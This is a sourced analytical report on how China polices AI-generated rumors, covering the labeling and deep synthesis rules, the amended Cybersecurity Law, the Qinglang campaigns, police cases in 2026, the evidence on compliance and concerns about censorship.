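The authorities mainly argue that AI has made convincing falsehoods so cheap to produce that corrections alone cannot keep up. The rumor-refutation service's November 2026 article reports that cloning a celebrity's voice costs as little as 1.98 yuan, and that a chatbot can turn one sentence into a 700-word report of an earthquake in Tianjin. Such text also includes details that readers take as signs of truth. In March 2025, for example, an article described the opening of China's first lawsuit over an AI misdiagnosis, with a date, a court and a patient's history, but the court told reporters that no such case existed. Shen Yang, co-author of the Tsinghua report on DeepSeek, explained in *如何对待AI生成的文章?*, a report on the hoax, that a model fills in such details by itself.

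Some of these falsehoods do serious harm. In its February 2025 review, China's joint rumor-refutation platform (中国互联网联合辟谣平台) described false pictures of collapsed houses after an earthquake in Xinjiang, and invented stories that hampered rescue work after a landslide in Sichuan. In a Shanghai case from 2026, an account with a medical-sounding name published an AI-written article claiming that stem cells could treat kidney disease, with trial data and accounts of two recovered patients. The person behind the article had no medical training and was recruiting patients for a clinic. A correction might come too late for patients who had already gone there for treatment.

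The argument also involves money. Nearly all the publicized offenders wanted traffic, and a company that publishes articles in bulk can treat a fine of 500 yuan as a small business expense, but it can't treat detention that way. The authorities can also point out that the penalties were graded, from warnings for people who passed on the post-80s rumor to prison for the makers of the Shaoxing video. People's Daily Online (2025) presents the effort as a way to curb the misuse of AI while promoting its responsible development.

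The case for punishment is strong for false disasters and medical fraud, but weaker for the 5.2% figure. The posts frightened people, and most of them probably earned advertising money, but no report describes a hampered rescue, a cheated customer or any disorder outside the internet. A prompt correction naming the accounts might have done as much good as three detentions.

It is also unclear whether the detentions deterred anyone. The similar rumor about people born in the 1990s spread in September 2026, fifteen months after the model cases, and used the same method. As 中华网 reported, the posts claimed that 170 million of 210 million remained, when the 2020 census had counted about 198 million. One repeat doesn't prove that deterrence failed, since nobody can count the rumors that people decided not to post.

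## How has China policed AI-made rumors since?

China also polices rumors by putting duties on AI chatbot makers, the platforms where people post, and app stores. The main AI rules it has issued since February 2025 apply more to these companies than to people like Xia, Yin and Zhu. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026) describes a rough division of labor in which the CAC supervises the companies, largely through its Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, and the Ministry of Public Security pursues users who make false content. It is unclear how the two agencies pass cases to each other.

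### The rules on AI-generated content

When the 5.2% figure appeared, China already had rules, in effect since January 2023, on "deep synthesis" (深度合成), the use of AI to make or alter text, images, sound or video. The rules, translated in the AI-law database AGORA as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), include question-and-answer dialogue in their definition, so they cover chatbots. Providers must verify their users' identities, review what users type and what the AI produces, and keep logs. They must also put a conspicuous label on chatbot text and other output that might mislead the public.

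Under Article 11, a provider that discovers someone has used its service to make or spread false information must promptly refute it, keep a record and tell the authorities. Sixth Tone assigns this duty to hosting platforms, but Article 11 places it on the AI service. The duty fits the post-80s rumor well, but to carry it out, the chatbot's maker would have had to notice an article on WeChat and connect it with one conversation among millions. No report describes a provider doing so.

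The CAC and three other government bodies published the labeling rules on 14 March 2025, less than four weeks after the Shanghai fact-check, but the draft dates from September 2024, before the rumor (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The public debate that March had other causes too. Cai's *China faces growing calls for compulsory labels on AI-generated content* describes a lawmaker's proposal and a supporting People's Daily commentary that mentioned DeepSeek, academic fraud and deepfake scams.

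The rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and require two kinds of label. People can see or hear a visible label, such as a notice at the start of a text. A hidden label sits in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored at the head of a file, and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) sets out who has to do what:

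| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| AI services | Add visible labels to output that might mislead people, including in files that users download or export; add hidden labels |
| Platforms | Check uploaded files for hidden labels; warn readers about AI-generated content; give users a way to declare it |
| App stores | Ask whether an app offers generative AI and check its labeling documents |
| Users | Declare AI-generated content when posting it; never maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label |

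The platform has to warn that content is AI-generated if the metadata show this, that it "might" be if only the user says so, and that it is "suspected" to be if the platform finds only traces of AI.

Users can also ask an AI service for output without a visible label. The service may agree if it tells them that they must label the content themselves, and it has to keep the logs for at least six months.

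Platforms don't have to look for unlabeled content. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, who heads a technical bureau at the CAC, explained that regulators left detection voluntary to keep costs down. They also chose metadata over digital watermarks because many small platforms couldn't have managed watermarks, which hide a signal in the content itself and are harder to remove.

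### Would a label have caught the 5.2% figure?

If the figure came from a chat, AI labels probably would not have stayed with it. Metadata are attached to a file, so a sentence copied from a chat window into a WeChat article carries none. The visible label would have been easy to leave out, as the chatbot's warnings were.

The rules also probably wouldn't have covered the article. They define AI-generated content as information that AI generated or synthesized, and don't mention human writing that repeats a claim from a chatbot. A platform that scanned such an article for traces of AI would not have found any in the figure "5.2%".

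Labels might have worked better on the material around the number. If someone made the graphic with an image generator, the file would have had a hidden label, though a screenshot would have lost it. Accounts that had a chatbot write the whole article would have had to declare it. But a label only shows where a text came from. People who used WeChat's AI search in February 2025 knew the answers came from a machine, and the search still gave them the wrong figure.

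The older duties to verify identities and keep logs were probably more useful in this case. Once the police had found the first accounts to post the number, they could have found the conversation in a provider's records, although there is no published evidence that they used such records.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The labeling rules leave penalties to other laws. One of these, the Cybersecurity Law, mentions AI for the first time in an amended version that came into force on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 mostly promises state support for AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power. It also calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision and, in the text that the People's Daily quoted, better ethical norms. The article doesn't mention rumors or labels, and its general aims give chatbot companies no specific task.

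Article 69 probably matters more for rumors. According to Gong and Wang's *Key Revisions and Compliance Recommendations of the PRC Cybersecurity Law*, it raises the fines for companies that fail to deal with illegal information on their services from 100,000 to 500,000 yuan to between 500,000 and 2 million. A responsible employee can be fined up to 200,000 yuan, which is 200 times the maximum for an ordinary person who spreads a rumor. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to delete posts they are unsure about.

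### The Qinglang campaigns

The CAC announced its 2025 Qinglang priorities on 21 February, three days after the fact-check. China Daily reported that AI misuse was a central priority. Others included misinformation from self-media accounts. There is no sign that the post-80s rumor led to these priorities. The campaigns are annual, and the official review of that month's rumors omits the 5.2% figure, though it lists the priorities and several AI-made rumors.

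The AI campaign began in April 2025 and had two phases. The first dealt with illegal AI apps and missing labels, and the second with rumors, impersonation and pornography, according to China Daily. On 30 April 2026, the CAC announced a longer campaign, lasting four months. It also covered unregistered AI models and "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

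The results below come from official announcements, as reported in MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) for the first row, TechNode (2026) for the second, 证券时报's *清朗AI专项行动首阶段成果公布 2.6万余个账号被处置* for the third, and Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) for the last.

| Announced | Drive | Items removed | Accounts penalized | AI products, sites or apps |
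|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2025 campaign, first phase | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | Over 3,500 |
| February 2026 | Unlabeled AI content | Over 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given |
| July 2026 | 2026 campaign, first phase | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 | Over 14,000 |
| September 2026 | 2026 campaign, second phase | Over 5.61 million | Over 49,000 | Over 2,400 |

The CAC's Chinese statement gives the 5.61 million figure in its account of the second phase, so the two phases together removed about 11.6 million items and penalized some 75,000 accounts. The English report in September seems to present 5.61 million as the total for the whole campaign, but the first phase alone had removed more than that.

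According to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026), the 2026 campaign also targeted "data poisoning". This means planting false material where AI models will learn it or look it up. Something similar happened in February 2025, when WeChat's AI search repeated the rumor, although nobody has shown that the articles were meant to mislead an AI model. In response, DeepSeek reportedly added software that looks for anomalies in the data it collects, and the makers of four other large chatbots reportedly tightened their checks on training material and output.

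### Police cases in 2026

The police published many of their 2026 cases during the summer floods. On 13 July they released 25 cases of flood and disaster rumors, in which they had criminally detained four people and given 23 others administrative penalties. Criminal detention, unlike administrative detention, holds a suspect during an investigation.

The OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation*, an entry with a machine-written summary, attributes all of these cases to AI. But 央视新闻's *编造传播涉汛涉灾谣言，4人被刑拘，23人被行政处罚* (2026) shows that most of the people had reposted old footage, passed off another region's flood as local, or typed a false claim. It mentions AI tools in only a few cases, including a fake video of a flooded distillery. The error may come from the end of Xinhua's report, which warns people not to invent disasters by copying, splicing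 or using AI software.

Using AI didn't obviously lead to heavier penalties either. The maker of the distillery video received an administrative penalty. Of the four people in criminal detention, two had made special-effects videos with unspecified software, one had used stolen pictures to suggest a drowning, and one had reposted flood footage from an earlier year.

The police announced 20 more cases of flood-related rumors on 23 July and 15 on 10 August. The August cases included an AI-altered typhoon notice in Shenzhen and false announcements of school closures in Qingyuan, according to Global Times' *Netizens issued penalties for fabricating, spreading flood-related rumors* (2026).

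Another 14 cases, on 18 August, concerned rumors about businesses. In one, according to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026), a man in Yangzhou falsely claimed that a company's official video of a drifting car was AI-generated. Labels may make such accusations a little easier to answer, but only if people trust that an unlabeled video is genuine.

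The most recent list, from 24 November, contains ten cases, all involving AI. Besides the glass-bridge video, Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) describes a man who faces criminal proceedings for fake pictures of himself in police uniform. A person who faked a video of a factory making toxic rice got only an administrative penalty. So did someone surnamed Sun, who invented a seizure of smuggled rare earths worth 4.6 billion yuan. Sun's case most resembles the post-80s rumor, because both attributed an impressive number to an official source that had never given it.

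### Is enforcement working?

Yu argues the regulator's case that false information now has less room to spread. He writes that in the first four months of the labeling rules, the main AI services labeled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and the main platforms added warnings to over 220 million. In an official survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents said they had noticed more labels, and 60% said the labels helped them recognize AI content.

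The figures show that the companies built the system and that people noticed it. They don't show how many users comply, because most chatbot answers are never posted and nobody knows how many of the 150 billion were posted. The survey also didn't test whether people believe fewer false claims.

The first phase of the 2026 campaign removed six times as many items as the first phase of the 2025 campaign, possibly because there was more bad content, the CAC searched harder, or the newer categories were broader. The totals also mix rumors with pornography, impersonation and violent cartoons, so the number of false statements removed is unknown.

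The Oxford China Policy Lab compares the 960,000 items removed over two months in 2025 with the more than 130 million videos that people in China upload every day. The removals equal less than 1% of one day's uploads. This shows how little a campaign can check, but it doesn't measure what the CAC missed, since most of those videos broke no rule.

The Lab's study is the most useful independent evidence on compliance. In June 2026, about nine months after the rules took effect, its author found many unlabeled videos on WeChat and the social media platform Rednote (小红书) that were clearly AI-generated. Taking a screenshot or changing the file format can erase the hidden label, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove the visible one. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina puts a watermark on free users' output but not on paying customers' output.

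Platforms also mistakenly label human work as AI-generated. Users of Rednote and Weibo have complained that this happened to their writing, and some artists now livestream their work to prove that they made it. The study didn't measure how often either error occurs. Its author looked for unlabeled videos and found them easily, so compliance isn't close to complete, but it could be, say, 50% or 90%.

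Some platforms do more than the rules require. Rednote dealt with over 800,000 AI-run accounts and nearly 150,000 fake AI-generated posts between January and April 2026. The Lab attributes this to business interest, because Rednote depends on people wanting to talk to other people. A platform that earns money from the volume of traffic has less reason to do this.

Invented mortality figures also circulated again in early February 2026, five months after the labeling rules took effect. Posts on X, Weibo and other platforms claimed that half of Chinese men die before the age of 68. Some cited "official 2024 data" that put the median age at death at 67.7 for men and 79.7 for women. Annie Lab found that the 2024 statistical yearbook does not list deaths by age, and calculated medians of about 73 for men and 79 for women from the 2020 census. Even 73 understates how long men can expect to live,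 because it partly reflects how many men there are at each age. Men's life expectancy at birth is 75.37 years.

Nobody has shown that AI produced this rumor. Some Chinese media suggested a hallucination, but Annie Lab considers it equally possible that a person made the figures up. Different posts credited the National Bureau of Statistics, the United Nations, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the census, which looks more like people adding sources to a number already in circulation. If no AI was involved, the labeling rules did not apply. The September rumor about the post-90s generation brings the total to three such figures in under two years, too few to show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

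### The concern about censorship

Li and Hallin criticize the courts for treating public feeling as a threat to order, and the same criticism applies to the rules for companies. The deep synthesis rules require AI services to keep to the "correct political direction" and forbid anyone to use them to "harm the image of the nation", which a true statement could do. The 2025 Qinglang priorities included combating the malicious stirring up of negative emotions, and the 2026 Spring Festival campaign targeted it alongside AI misuse (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). The grievances in the post-80s posts could have fallen into that category even if the statistics had been accurate.

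Some of the 2026 cases strengthen this concern. A man surnamed Du in Nanning, who was on the July flood list, had posted pictures of a construction site and blamed work on a hillside for a natural disaster. The police called this a rumor but did not explain in the list how they had ruled out the construction as a cause. The Hong Kong China News Agency reported that in June a military media center announced action against accounts that had made AI spoof videos of the defense ministry's spokesperson, though few viewers are likely to mistake a spoof for news.

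Pessimistic statistics particularly worry some officials. Li Siyu (李思宇), of a provincial Communist Party school, writes in *生成式人工智能可能引发的舆论风险及防范对策* that developers should protect ideological security by screening training data for forged growth rates and altered unemployment figures. Forged figures are worth screening out, but a filter that looks for gloomy numbers will also catch accurate ones and miss forged figures that are too cheerful.

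The authorities respond partly with the argument they also use to justify punishing individuals, that corrections alone can't keep up. Li Siyu describes a company in Nanchang that used AI to publish 4,000 to 7,000 false articles a day at its peak. The CAC says its campaigns protect users' rights and the orderly growth of AI. Yu adds that many countries use labeling, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar requirements.

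This is a good defense of labels, which apply to true and false content alike and leave the post up, but a weaker one of 11.6 million removals that nobody outside the system can inspect. The CAC's September statement gives examples under seven headings but partly masks the account names and doesn't reproduce any posts. If the CAC published a random sample of the removed content, outsiders could see how much of it was false.
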